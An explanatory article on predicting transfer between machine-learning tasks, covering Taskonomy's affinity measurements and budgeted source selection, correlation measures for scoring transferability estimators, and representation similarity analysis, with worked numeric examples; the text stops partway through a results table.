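# Predicting how well one task's training helps another: Taskonomy, representation similarity, conditional entropy and optimal-transport dataset distance compared

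## Source tasks, target tasks and how a prediction of transfer is scored

Transfer learning means reusing a machine-learning model trained on one task, the source task, to do another, the target task. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by working through examples. Good training needs many labelled examples, and many tasks have few, so engineers often adapt a network already trained on a large dataset instead of starting from random weights.

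The choice of source matters, and many trained networks are now publicly available. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, point out that the simple method of adapting every candidate and keeping the best takes a prohibitive amount of computing. Researchers have therefore looked for scores, called transferability estimators, that predict how well each source will do, with little computing and before any adaptation.

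### From recognising faces to spotting baldness

Photographs of faces labelled with names are easy to gather from the internet, but photographs labelled with attributes such as "bald" or "high cheekbones" are much rarer. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, therefore trained a network on two large collections of named faces to recognise people, then reused it on CelebA, a set of about 202,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

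A network like theirs has two parts, and the whole calculation is

P(y | x) = h(w(x))

Here x is the photograph and w is all the layers before the last. Together, these layers turn the photograph into a list of numbers, called the network's representation of the photograph, or its features. The last layer, h, is called the head and turns the features into a probability for each possible label y. In a face recogniser the labels are people, so the head is no use for detecting baldness. The features may still be useful, since a hairline helps to tell one person from another.

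Training adjusts the weights to make a measure of error small. For classification the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over n examples and yᵢ is the correct label of example xᵢ. Only the probability that the network gave to the right answer counts. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30, so a confident mistake is expensive. The log-likelihood is the same quantity with its sign reversed,

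l = (1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) = −L

and it is better the closer it comes to zero from below. Several estimators come with theorems about the log-likelihood rather than about accuracy, the share of examples a model gets right.

The features can pass to the target task in two main ways. In frozen-feature transfer the engineer leaves w alone and trains only a new head k on the target's labels:

minimise L(w, k) over k, with w fixed

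In fine-tuning the features change too:

minimise L(w, k) over both w and k, with w starting from its source values

Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, also studied an intermediate option that freezes the early layers and retrains several of the later ones.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a small network trained from scratch on 30 target images reached 63.6% accuracy on average over eight runs. Training a new head on frozen source features reached 69.5%, and fine-tuning reached 76.7%. Fine-tuning changed the old weights about thirty times more slowly than the new head, because large updates from so few images would have destroyed the features learned from the source task. Accuracy also varied far more across the runs from scratch, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, compared with about one point for either kind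 of transfer.

Tran and colleagues used frozen features. For each attribute they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, in place of the head. They kept it simple on purpose, because a more powerful classifier could have made up for information that the features lacked. For comparison they trained a separate network from scratch for each attribute. Accuracies on the test photographs, for five of the 40 attributes:

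| Attribute | Transferred face recogniser | Network trained for the attribute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 99.2% | 98.5% | +0.7 |
| Bald | 99.1% | 99.0% | +0.1 |
| Smiling | 90.9% | 93.3% | −2.4 |
| Mouth open | 90.1% | 94.3% | −4.2 |
| Young | 89.9% | 87.9% | +2.0 |

Attributes of the person transferred well, but attributes of a passing expression did not. This makes sense because a good face recogniser has to identify a woman as the same person whether or not she is smiling.

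### Final accuracy and gain

Transferability is how well a model trained on the source task performs on the target task after adaptation. It can be measured by final accuracy or by the gain over training without the source, and the two can rank targets differently. In the table, the face recogniser reaches slightly higher final accuracy on "smiling" than on "young", but compared with training without the source, it helps with "young" and hurts with "smiling".

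"Bald" has very high accuracy but a gain close to zero, partly because only about 2% of the training faces are bald, a share calculated from the label statistics Tran and colleagues list. A program that always answered "not bald" would score nearly 98%. About half the faces are smiling, so 90.9% accuracy on that task is far better than guessing.

When the source makes things worse, the result is negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formal definition through the negative transfer gap,

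gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

in which A is a training method, S the source data, T the target data, ∅ the absence of any source, and R the average loss on new target examples. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. The same A stands on both sides deliberately. If the comparison were with the best target-only method anyone could find, a difference might come from the methods and have nothing to do with the source.

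By that standard, the −2.4 for "smiling" is at most suggestive. The face recogniser had 101 layers and frozen features, while the networks for single attributes had 18 layers, all of them trained.

*EMG-FM-Bench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using electromyography, the recording of electrical activity in muscles. It trained nine models on each of 19 classification datasets twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Averaged over the datasets, six models did better with pretraining and three did better without it. MOMENT-S had the highest average accuracy after fine-tuning, 60.1%, but the same design reached 57.4% from scratch, so pretraining added under three points. Chronos-2-S had a lower accuracy, 54.3%, but gained 16 points from pretraining. Pretraining lowered MOMENT-B's accuracy by more than ten points, from 57.3% to 46.8%, yet MOMENT-B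 was the best of the nine with frozen features.

The 60.1% matters to someone who needs a working muscle-signal classifier, while the 16-point gain over training from scratch matters to someone who wants to know whether a source task taught anything useful. For a single target, both measures rank the sources in the same order if the sources share a network design and training method, because the from-scratch baseline is then the same for all of them. The rankings can differ when the designs differ, as in the muscle data, or when the targets differ, as with the face attributes.

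Gain also depends on how much target data there is. Wang and colleagues note that with no labelled target examples the baseline is close to random, so a source can hardly do harm, but with many labelled examples even a slightly different source may hurt. Tran and colleagues found that when training photographs were few, the transferred recogniser beat dedicated networks by a wide margin on "male" and "double chin".

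*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) proves, in a simplified theoretical setting, that even a well-trained source model can harm performance on the target task if the two tasks share only a weak signal. Training on the source makes the weights too large, and after transfer they amplify noise in the target data instead of the weak shared signal.

### One target with many sources, or one source with many targets

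Transfer accuracies can be arranged in a grid with a row for each source and a column for each target. An engineer with a new task looks down one column for the best source, which Ibrahim and colleagues call source model selection. A researcher with one trained network looks along one row to see where it will be useful, which they call target task selection. Some papers test estimators on both problems and others on only one. Doing well at target task selection is little evidence that an estimator will do well at source model selection.

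To see why, suppose an estimator scores each pairing only by how easy the target is. It may do very well along a row, since easy targets tend to end with high accuracy whatever the source. Down a column, it gives every source the same score, so it can't help choose between them. An estimator that always preferred the largest network would have the opposite fault, giving every target in a row the same score.

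Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran almost exactly this test in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*. They used one image classifier as the source and made 100 smaller tasks from each of four datasets, each task keeping between 2% and 100% of the classes. Then they measured how well several estimators ordered the tasks, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly right). Counting the classes alone scored 0.87 on average. LogME, which had won more of their comparisons for choosing a source dataset than any other estimator, scored −0.78. When every task kept half the classes, so that counting could not help, LogME scored 0.46.

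The choice between accuracy and gain comes in here as well. Ibrahim and colleagues argued that raw accuracy is the wrong target when tasks have different numbers of classes, C, because a task with ten classes is harder to get right by luck than one with five. They proposed relative accuracy,

(accuracy − 1/C) / (1/C)

which measures the gain over random guessing. Against this measure LEEP, another estimator, had a correlation of −0.95 on tasks cut from the image dataset CIFAR-100, with anything from 2 to 100 classes. Agostinelli and colleagues had LEEP at 0.91 on tasks cut from the same dataset in much the same way, but judged by plain accuracy. The two experiments differ in other respects, including how much of the network they retrained, but the definition of success probably accounts for most of the reversal.

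Relative accuracy favours targets with many classes about as strongly as plain accuracy favours targets with few. A two-class task solved at 95% scores 0.9, while a 100-class task solved at 70% scores 69. Neither bias affects the choice among sources for a given target, because the number of classes, C, is the same for every source. In a comparison of nine source networks on the same dataset, with only the head retrained, LEEP's correlation with accuracy was 0.84.

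### Scoring the prediction

To test an estimator, researchers need to know how well each transfer actually works, which they can only learn by doing the transfers. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) describes the usual procedure for one target and a pool of source models. Researchers fine-tune each model with several training settings, pick the setting that does best on validation data, and record the accuracy on test data. The paper's grid has four learning rates and five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so each target requires 20 trial runs per model, or 220 for a pool of eleven. Sorting the models by test accuracy gives the reference ranking, which can itself shift with the training settings.

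The estimator also gives each model a score, and a correlation shows how well the scores and accuracies agree. Four correlation measures are common, all ranging from −1 to 1. Here Mᵢ is the score of source i and Aᵢ is its accuracy after transfer.

Pearson correlation measures how close the points (Mᵢ, Aᵢ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)(Aᵢ − Ā) / √( Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)² · Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² )

with M̄ and Ā the averages. It can punish an estimator that has the order exactly right but an odd scale. Spearman correlation avoids this by replacing every score and accuracy with its rank and applying the same formula.

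Kendall correlation goes through the sources two at a time. Each pair that the estimator puts in the right order counts +1 and each pair in the wrong order −1, and the result is the average:

τ = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

It treats a mistake at the bottom of the list like a mistake at the top, though nobody cares which of two poor sources is worse. Weighted Kendall correlation corrects for that. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, who had web pages and social networks in mind, gave each pair the weight

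1/(r + 1) + 1/(s + 1)

where r and s are the ranks of its two members, counting from zero. The result is the weight of the right pairs minus the weight of the wrong ones, divided by the total weight. In work on transfer the ranks are those of the reference ranking.

Take five sources with true accuracies of 90%, 88%, 80%, 74% and 68%. One estimator swaps the top two and gets the rest right, and another swaps only the bottom two. Each has nine pairs right out of ten and one wrong, so Kendall gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 both times. For the weighted version, the five ranks contribute 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Every source appears in four pairs, so the total weight is 4 × 2.283 = 9.13. The top pair weighs 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and swapping it moves that weight from right to wrong:

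(9.13 − 2 × 1.5) / 9.13 = 0.67

The bottom pair has a weight of 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, so swapping those two sources gives a score of 0.90. The weighted sum has to be divided by the total weight. Singh and colleagues print a formula that divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give a perfect ranking of these five sources a score of only 0.91.

In the next table, each estimator gives the sources scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in its predicted order. In the last row the order is still perfect, but the top score is 100 instead of 5. The final column shows relative top-1 accuracy, which is the accuracy of the source the estimator ranks first divided by the accuracy of the source that is actually best. Agostinelli and colleagues also used this measure.

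| Prediction | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Weighted Kendall | Relative top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Perfect order, top score 100 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation falls more after the bottom swap, because the accuracies there are six points apart, compared with two at the top. Weighted Kendall falls more after the top swap, although the user loses only two points of accuracy. When the leading sources are nearly level, a tiny difference in accuracy can change weighted Kendall considerably but relative top-1 accuracy very little.

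The choice of correlation measure can change which estimator ranks best in a published comparison. *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (2021) introduced the estimator TransRate, which had the highest weighted Kendall on 10 of 12 target datasets, while the older H-score had the highest Pearson on 8 of the same 12. Weighted Kendall has since become the usual choice. Under any of these measures, a high score on a small pool of sources may be due to chance. With five sources, a random order reaches a plain Kendall of 0.8 or better one time in 24.

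Methods for predicting transfer differ mainly in what they measure. Taskonomy, a project on vision tasks, runs the transfers and measures the results. Representation similarity compares the features that two trained networks produce for the same inputs. Conditional entropy uses only the labels of the two tasks. LEEP, H-score and LogME run a source model on the target data and score its outputs against the target labels. Optimal transport measures the distance between the two datasets and needs no trained network for either task.

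## Taskonomy: measuring transfer between 26 vision tasks

The most direct way to find out which source task helps a target task is to try them all. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) did this for 26 vision tasks in *Taskonomy*. They trained a network for each task, measured how well its features worked for the other tasks, and used the results to work out which few tasks were worth labelling in full. The transfers took 47,886 GPU-hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU.

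Some of the tasks deal with the flat image, such as finding edges or removing noise. Many deal with the three-dimensional scene, such as estimating depth (each point's distance from the camera), surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each point), or the camera's movement between two photographs. A few deal with meaning, such as naming the room or the main object. Four tasks served only as sources because their outputs aren't useful in themselves: restoring the colours of a grey photograph, reassembling a photograph cut into pieces, filling in a blanked-out region, and a random projection. The other 22 were both sources and targets.

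Zamir and colleagues trained the networks for all 26 tasks on the same photographs, because differences between image sets could have affected how well the tasks transferred. No large set of real photographs had labels for every task, so they built one with about 4 million indoor images of some 600 buildings. A program calculated depth, surface normals and many other labels from three-dimensional scans of the buildings. For objects and scenes, they used the outputs of existing classifiers as labels. People who checked the scene labels found no plausible answer among the top five for 6.3% of the images.

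The main experiments used only a small part of this collection, because the pattern of transfers stopped changing when the team added more images. The source networks were trained on 120,000 images and the transfers on up to 16,000 others. Another 17,000 were used for testing, and no building appeared in more than one set.

### A network for each task

Each source network had an encoder, which produced the representation, and a decoder, which served as the head. All 26 encoders had the same design, a 50-layer convolutional network (a type that scans an image with small filters). Each encoder reduced a photograph to 2,048 numbers, arranged as a 16 × 16 grid with eight numbers in each cell. The decoders had to differ because the tasks required different kinds of output, such as a depth map or the name of a room.

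A source network may transfer badly because its task is only weakly related to the target task, or because the network never learned its own task well. To check for poor training, Taskonomy compared each network with a baseline that ignored the image and always gave the statistically best guess. The networks beat this baseline on 92.4% of test images on average. Those that estimated camera movement were weakest, and one of them beat the baseline on only 60.2%. A low transfer score from one of these networks may reflect poor training more than a weak relation between the tasks.

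### Why the readouts are small

To transfer from source s to target t, Zamir and colleagues froze the source's encoder and trained a new decoder, a "readout function", to predict the target's labels from the encoder's output.

The readout was deliberately limited to two convolutional layers and little training data. A photograph contains all the information that a depth estimator uses, so a large decoder with plenty of data could learn depth directly from the pixels, and would do nearly as well from any source whose features kept most of the picture. A small readout succeeds only if the source's encoder has already computed most of what the target needs, so the readout's error measures how easy the target is to extract from those features. Tran and colleagues kept their classifier of face attributes linear for the same reason.

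The differences between sources shrank as the readouts received more target images, so the team computed a second set of transfers with only 1,000 images. *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect in more than 2,000 transfers between 20 other datasets. Of the transfers that helped when the target had few labelled images, only 43% still gave a significant benefit with the full training set.

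### Combining several sources

Pairing each of the 22 targets with the 25 other tasks gives 550 transfers. A target may also benefit from several sources at once, which Zamir and colleagues call a higher-order transfer. The readout then receives the representations from several encoders side by side. Testing every pair of sources would take 6,600 readouts, and every set of four would take 278,300. The researchers therefore kept the five best single sources for each target and tried all 26 combinations of two to five of them. For larger sets, they tried only the top six sources, the top seven and so on, up to all 25. In total, they trained about 3,000 transfer networks.

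Using two to four sources together often worked better than using the best single source. Features from the networks for surface normals and occlusion edges (where one object hides part of another) were together a good starting point for reshading, the task of predicting how the scene would look with a light at the camera.

The shortcut assumes that a source that does poorly alone will add little when combined with others. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same top-five rule to brain scans in *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, and list as a limitation that it may miss sources that are weak individually but useful jointly.

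Going from source to target through an intermediate task gave nearly the same loss as going directly, so the final map contains no chains of transfers. This result probably depends on Taskonomy's frozen encoders, since the intermediate task added only another small readout. Mensink and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled web photographs, and fine-tuned the whole network at each stage, so the intermediate task could change every layer. When target data were scarce, adding an intermediate source improved on going straight from ImageNet for 85% of their targets.

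### Comparing sources when losses have different scales

The transfers produce a loss for every source and target, but a loss for depth and a loss for naming objects are in different units. Rescaling each target's losses to run from 0 to 1 would not solve the problem, because the quality of the output may improve quickly over one part of the range and hardly at all over another. Zamir and colleagues therefore used only the order of the losses. For each target they compared the sources two at a time and counted the share of test images on which source i gave a better result than source j. They then divided this share by the share on which j did better:

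wᵢⱼ = (share of images where i beats j) / (share of images where j beats i)

Taskonomy limits every share to between 0.001 and 0.999 before dividing, to avoid division by zero when a source loses on every image.

In an example with three sources and one target, source 1 beats source 2 on 60% of images and source 3 on 80%, and source 2 beats source 3 on 70%. The ratios of wins to losses are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The table gives the ratio for the source in each row against the source in each column.

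| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Source 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Source 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1 |

These ratios do not quite agree with each other. If source 1 is 1.5 times as good as source 2, and source 2 is 2.33 times as good as source 3, then source 1 should be 3.5 times as good as source 3, but the table has 4. The method needs one score per source that fits all the comparisons as well as possible, and it takes the scores from the table's principal eigenvector. This is a list of numbers v that keeps its proportions when the table W multiplies it:

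W v = λ v

Here λ is the largest number for which such a list exists. Each source's score is proportional to the sum of its ratios, each weighted by the opponent's score, so a win over a strong source counts for more than the same win over a weak one.

The scores are found by repeated multiplication. If every score starts at 1, multiplying the table by the scores gives its row sums, 6.5, 4 and 1.68, and dividing these by their total gives 0.534, 0.328 and 0.138. Multiplying the table by these new scores and dividing by the total again gives 0.527, 0.336 and 0.138. Further rounds don't change the first two decimals, so the scores are about 0.53, 0.34 and 0.14. Their ratios are 1.57, 2.44 and 3.83, each close to a measured value. The procedure comes from operations research, where it is called the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

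Using only the order of the sources discards the margin between them, so a source that wins narrowly on 60% of images gets the same ratio as one that wins on 60% by a wide margin. The scores for each target also add up to one, however well the target is learned. They can therefore rank the sources for one target (source model selection), but they can't show which target a given source would serve with the highest accuracy.

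### Choosing sources under a budget

The scores, or affinities, show which source is best for each target. They are not enough to choose which few tasks to label on a limited budget, because those tasks must together serve many targets. Zamir and colleagues made that choice with a binary integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1.

Xia and colleagues write the constraints with separate letters for tasks and transfers, which makes them easier to read. Let zₛ be 1 if task s gets full training, and let yₑ be 1 if the plan uses transfer e. Each transfer runs from one or more sources to a target t(e), and training a task in full counts as a transfer from that task to itself. The affinity of transfer e is pₑ, the importance of target t is rₜ, the cost of labelling source s is ℓₛ, and the budget is γ. The program is

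maximise Σ r₍t(e)₎ · pₑ · yₑ, summed over all transfers e

subject to three constraints:

1. yₑ ≤ zₛ for every source s of transfer e. The plan can use a transfer only if all its sources get full training.
2. Σ yₑ = 1 over the transfers e that lead to t, for every target t. Each target gets exactly one transfer.
3. Σ ℓₛ zₛ ≤ γ. The labels for the chosen sources must fit the budget.

If all labels cost the same, γ is the number of tasks to train in full. An exact solver finds the best plan in a fraction of a second.

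The best plan for a whole set of targets can include a source that is not the best for any of them. Suppose there are three possible sources and two equally important targets, with these affinities:

| Source | Target 1 | Target 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With a budget of one source, the best choice is C, which ranks second for both targets. With a budget of two, A and B together score 1.10, while C paired with either of them scores 0.95, so the best plan no longer includes C. The best plan for a larger budget therefore need not contain the best plan for a smaller one, and someone who buys labels one task at a time may end up with the wrong set.

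### How well the chosen transfers worked

Zamir and colleagues judged a plan by two win rates. Gain is the share of test images on which the transferred network beats one trained from scratch on the same small target dataset. Quality is the share on which it beats a network trained for the target task on all 120,000 images.

Taskonomy reports that, for a set of ten tasks, its method cut the number of labelled examples by roughly two thirds with almost no loss in performance. The data split can account for a saving of that size. Training ten separate networks on 120,000 examples each takes 1.2 million labelled examples. Fully training two source networks and transferring to the other eight tasks with 16,000 images each takes 368,000, which is 69% fewer. Three sources and seven transfers take 472,000, or 61% fewer. The saving is only in labels, since choosing the right two or three sources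 required first running thousands of transfers.

Some transfers did better than full training, although their readouts were trained on far fewer images. Even when the budget allowed all 26 tasks to be trained in full, the best plan used transfers for a few targets.

To test whether the choice of transfers mattered, the team compared the computed plan with many random plans that obeyed the same constraints and used the same budget. The computed plan did much better at every budget, which shows that the affinities carry information about the tasks. The test is fairly easy, though, because a random plan often gives a target a source that any engineer would have rejected. A simple rule, such as labelling the tasks with the highest average affinity, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

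Another test treated each task in turn as new, with 16,000 labelled images, no network of its own and all the other tasks available as sources. The chosen transfers usually did worse than full training, but often only slightly, with win rates around 40%. They also beat features from a network trained on ImageNet, then the usual starting point in computer vision. That network was AlexNet, a 2012 design much shallower than Taskonomy's 50-layer encoders, and it was trained on web photographs rather than building interiors. These differences, rather than a better choice of task, probably explain some of the margin.

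The team also checked whether its ranking of sources held on photographs from other datasets. They ranked the sources for scene classification on their own images, then used the same networks on Places, a public collection of scene photographs. The Spearman correlation between the predicted ranking and the measured accuracy was 0.857. For object classification on ImageNet it was 0.823. Both correlations are high, but both targets are classification tasks, and the team kept only categories likely to occur in their own dataset, such as homes, hotels, workplaces, furniture and appliances. The result therefore shows that the ranking carries over to indoor photographs from other datasets, but not that it carries over to street scenes or aerial images.

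### Normals help depth more than depth helps normals

The affinity from task s to task t can differ from the affinity from t to s. In the best-known example from Taskonomy, Zamir and colleagues found that transfer worked better from surface normals to depth than from depth to surface normals. One might expect the opposite, because a surface's slope is simply the rate at which its depth changes from one point to the next, while recovering depth from slopes means adding up many small changes across the image.

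On Taskonomy's normalised scale, saying that surface normals transfer better to depth than depth does to normals means that normals rank higher among the sources for depth than depth ranks among the sources for normals. It doesn't mean that the network predicts depth more accurately than normals, because the two outputs have no common unit.

A likely reason is that small errors in depth become large errors in slope. If a network looks at two points one centimetre apart on a wall three metres away and places one of them a centimetre too far back, the depth error is about 0.3%, but the surface between the points appears to tilt by 45 degrees. A network trained on depth can therefore reach a low loss with features that are useless for slope.

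*GeoNet++* (2020) supports the idea that networks do not easily learn to compute surface normals from a depth map. In its comparison of methods, plain convolutional networks learned the mapping poorly, and a simple least-squares fit beat them on every measure. Taskonomy's readout was also a small convolutional network, and it worked from a compressed representation instead of the depth map itself.

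Joint training, in which one network learns several tasks at once, shows the same imbalance. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, found that adding normals improved the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, while predictions of normals tended to get worse. They suggest that normals help because they are constant across a flat surface and change sharply at its edges. In *Enabling Asymmetric Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Task Learning with Self-Auxiliaries* (2024), all the joint-training methods compared on NYUv2, another set of indoor images, improved depth and worsened normals.

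Joint training is only indirect evidence about transfer, however. Using Taskonomy's images, Standley's team tested whether tasks that transfer well to each other also train well together. In four settings the correlation lay between −0.12 and −0.24, and none was significant. Each setting had only ten pairs of tasks, so the study would have missed any correlation much weaker than 0.6. Still, in the small-network setting, depth and normals had the highest transfer affinity of the ten pairs but performed slightly worse when trained together than separately. One difference is that Taskonomy's readouts use only the encoder's final output, while joint training can share every layer.

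### Other networks and other images

Zamir and colleagues accept that their results are in principle specific to their networks and data, so they tested how stable the taxonomy was. They changed the design of the source networks and readouts, varied network size by a factor of four and the amount of transfer data by a factor of 16, split the data differently, and dropped tasks from the list. The taxonomy hardly changed, which is good evidence that it does not depend on a single design decision, at least among convolutional networks trained on photographs of building interiors.

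The indoor photographs are a bigger limitation, because using the same images for every task made it impossible to see how much the images themselves matter. Mensink and colleagues varied both. Their datasets covered seven kinds of image, among them driving, aerial and underwater scenes, and four types of task: segmentation (labelling each pixel), object detection, depth, and finding body joints. They counted a transfer as positive if it beat fine-tuning directly from ImageNet by more than 2%, and as negative if it was worse by more than 2%. Fine-tuning from ImageNet is a stronger baseline than Taskonomy's training from scratch, which it beat in every one of their experiments. With few target images, the results were:

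| Kind of image | Type of task | Positive | Negative | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 69% | 17% | 64 |
| Same | Different | 43% | 37% | 49 |
| Different | Same | 14% | 55% | 242 |
| Different | Different | 5% | 79% | 154 |

Sources trained on similar images but a different task gave positive transfer three times as often as sources trained on the same task but different kinds of images. Taskonomy measured the second row of this table in detail. Its affinities can guide the choice among sources trained on similar images, but someone whose candidates come from many collections should probably compare the images first.

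The same experiments confirmed that transfer between types of task is asymmetric. Within a single dataset, segmentation helped object detection, but not the other way around. Each of these comparisons rests on one to three experiments. When a different type of task helped, a source with the same type of task and kind of image as the target helped more.

### Adding tasks and building new maps

Adding a task to the map requires new measurements. A new target needs labelled images and a readout trained from each existing source. The average transfer took about 16 GPU hours, so 25 would take about 400, not counting transfers that combine several sources. A new source needs a fully trained network and a readout for every target. The scores must then be recalculated, because each target's scores sum to one across its sources. Zamir and colleagues showed with their new-task test that adding one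 target is practical, but they list a growing set of tasks among the open problems.

*Uncovering cognitive taskonomy through transfer learning in masked autoencoder-based fMRI reconstruction* (2024) applied Taskonomy's method to recordings of brain activity from people doing 23 mental and physical tasks, to map transfer between them. A network learned to fill in hidden parts of the recordings for one task. Its encoder then stayed fixed while a new decoder learned from 1% of the data for another task. Transfer worked best between tasks in the same category, particularly between left- and right-foot tasks and between left- and right-hand tasks.

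Xia and colleagues extended this map to several sources at a time, with 1,127 trained models. All their targets share one objective, reconstructing a recording, so they could divide the loss after transfer by the loss of a network trained on all the target's data instead of running pairwise contests. When they ran the integer program with budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 tasks, it repeatedly selected several working-memory tasks that were not consistently the strongest individual sources, like source C in the example above. They did not compare the selected tasks with randomly chosen ones, so the plan's practical value is still unknown.

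The largest change since 2018 is in the networks. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, point out that Taskonomy comes from before the time of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that engineers now adapt to many uses. They took three sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on one of 13 perception tasks and tested it on the others. The model got no training on the target, so this measures a side effect of fine-tuning and not transfer followed by adaptation. Their score is the share of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy that the source task closes:

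(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

A rise from 90% to 93% scores 0.30, and a rise from 40% to 50% scores 0.17. Unlike Taskonomy's contests, the score reflects the size of the improvement. It is negative when accuracy falls, and a drawback is that even a small drop from a very high accuracy gives a large negative score.

Positive transfer grew with model size. The largest group of tasks that all helped one another had three or four members in the two smaller models and nine in the largest. Zamir and colleagues found little change when they varied network size by a factor of four, so the difference here may come from the wider range of sizes or the different kind of model. Some effects held at every size. For example, fine-tuning on semantic correspondence (matching equivalent parts of different objects) consistently helped other tasks.

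Sachdeva and colleagues also used their map to choose training data for a target that had none, in an experiment they call preliminary. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training on a mixture of data from the best-scoring source tasks beat training on random mixtures for several targets. For two of them, jigsaw puzzles and locating objects, it also beat training on the target task itself.

Researchers still use the original dataset and networks. *Virtual Task Prompting for Multi-Task Scene Understanding* (2026) tests joint training on 13 of the 26 tasks, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes the released networks in a comparison of 162 vision models. Researchers also use the affinities as a reference for methods that try to predict transfer without running it. *Task2Box* (2024) trains a model on some of the measured affinities and checks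 how well it predicts the rest. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compares the features of the trained networks instead of running the transfers.

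## Representation similarity: comparing trained networks instead of transferring between them

Taskonomy needed a training run for every transfer it measured. In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, Kshitij Dwivedi and Gemma Roig tried to rank source tasks using only the networks trained on each task. They assumed that networks trained on related tasks represent images in similar ways, and that a source will transfer well if its features resemble those of a network trained on the target. Their method, representation similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with computer models.

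### Comparing two networks on the same images

RSA passes the same set of images through both networks and records the features each one produces. Within each network, it then compares the images two at a time:

dissimilarity(i, j) = 1 − ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the list of features for image i, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between two such lists. If one image has the features (1, 2, 3) and another has (2, 4, 6), the correlation is 1 and the dissimilarity is 0. If the second image has (3, 2, 1), the correlation is −1 and the dissimilarity is 2. The dissimilarities fill a square table with a row and a column for each image, and n images give n(n − 1)/2 different pairs.

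Each network now has its own table, and RSA compares the two by Spearman correlation. When no two pairs tie, the formula is

r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of image pairs and d is the difference between the ranks that the two networks give to a pair.

Suppose images 1 and 2 show kitchens and images 3 and 4 show bedrooms. These four images form six pairs, and rank 1 goes to the pair that a network represents most similarly.

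| Image pair | Rank in network A | Rank in network B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so r = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. The two networks represent largely the same images as alike.

The networks can have different numbers of features, because RSA never matches a feature in one network to a feature in the other. For four images, a network with 512 features and one with 2,048 both produce six numbers, one for each pair of images.

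### Tests on Taskonomy and Pascal VOC

Dwivedi and Roig ran 500 Taskonomy images through the trained networks for 20 of its tasks and compared the encoders' final outputs, the same 2,048 numbers that Taskonomy's readouts had used. After the encoders' first block of layers, the features were very similar across tasks. They diverged with depth, and by the final output the tasks fell into groups dealing with the flat image, the three-dimensional scene and meaning. Comparing the labels in the same way did not recover these groups, because the result mostly reflected the output format.

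Taskonomy's measured affinities were available as a check for 17 of the tasks. On average, RSA's scores correlated with those affinities at 0.70 (Pearson) and 0.76 (Spearman). The next table shows how often the source that RSA ranked first was among the best. Its last column gives the number expected from picking at random among the 16 other tasks.

| RSA's first choice was | Targets, out of 17 | Expected by chance |
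|---|---|---|
| The best source | 7 | 1 |
| Among the best three | 14 | 3 |
| Among the best five | 16 | 5 |

This is far better than chance, but the conditions were favourable. All the source networks had the same encoder design and training photographs, so differences between their features came almost entirely from the task.

Pascal VOC, a public set of everyday photographs, was a harder test because the images were new to the sources. The target was semantic segmentation, for which the usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area that either one covers, and then averages over the classes. Dwivedi and Roig fine-tuned networks that started from different Taskonomy encoders:

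| Starting point, in RSA's order | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Object classification | 64.9% |
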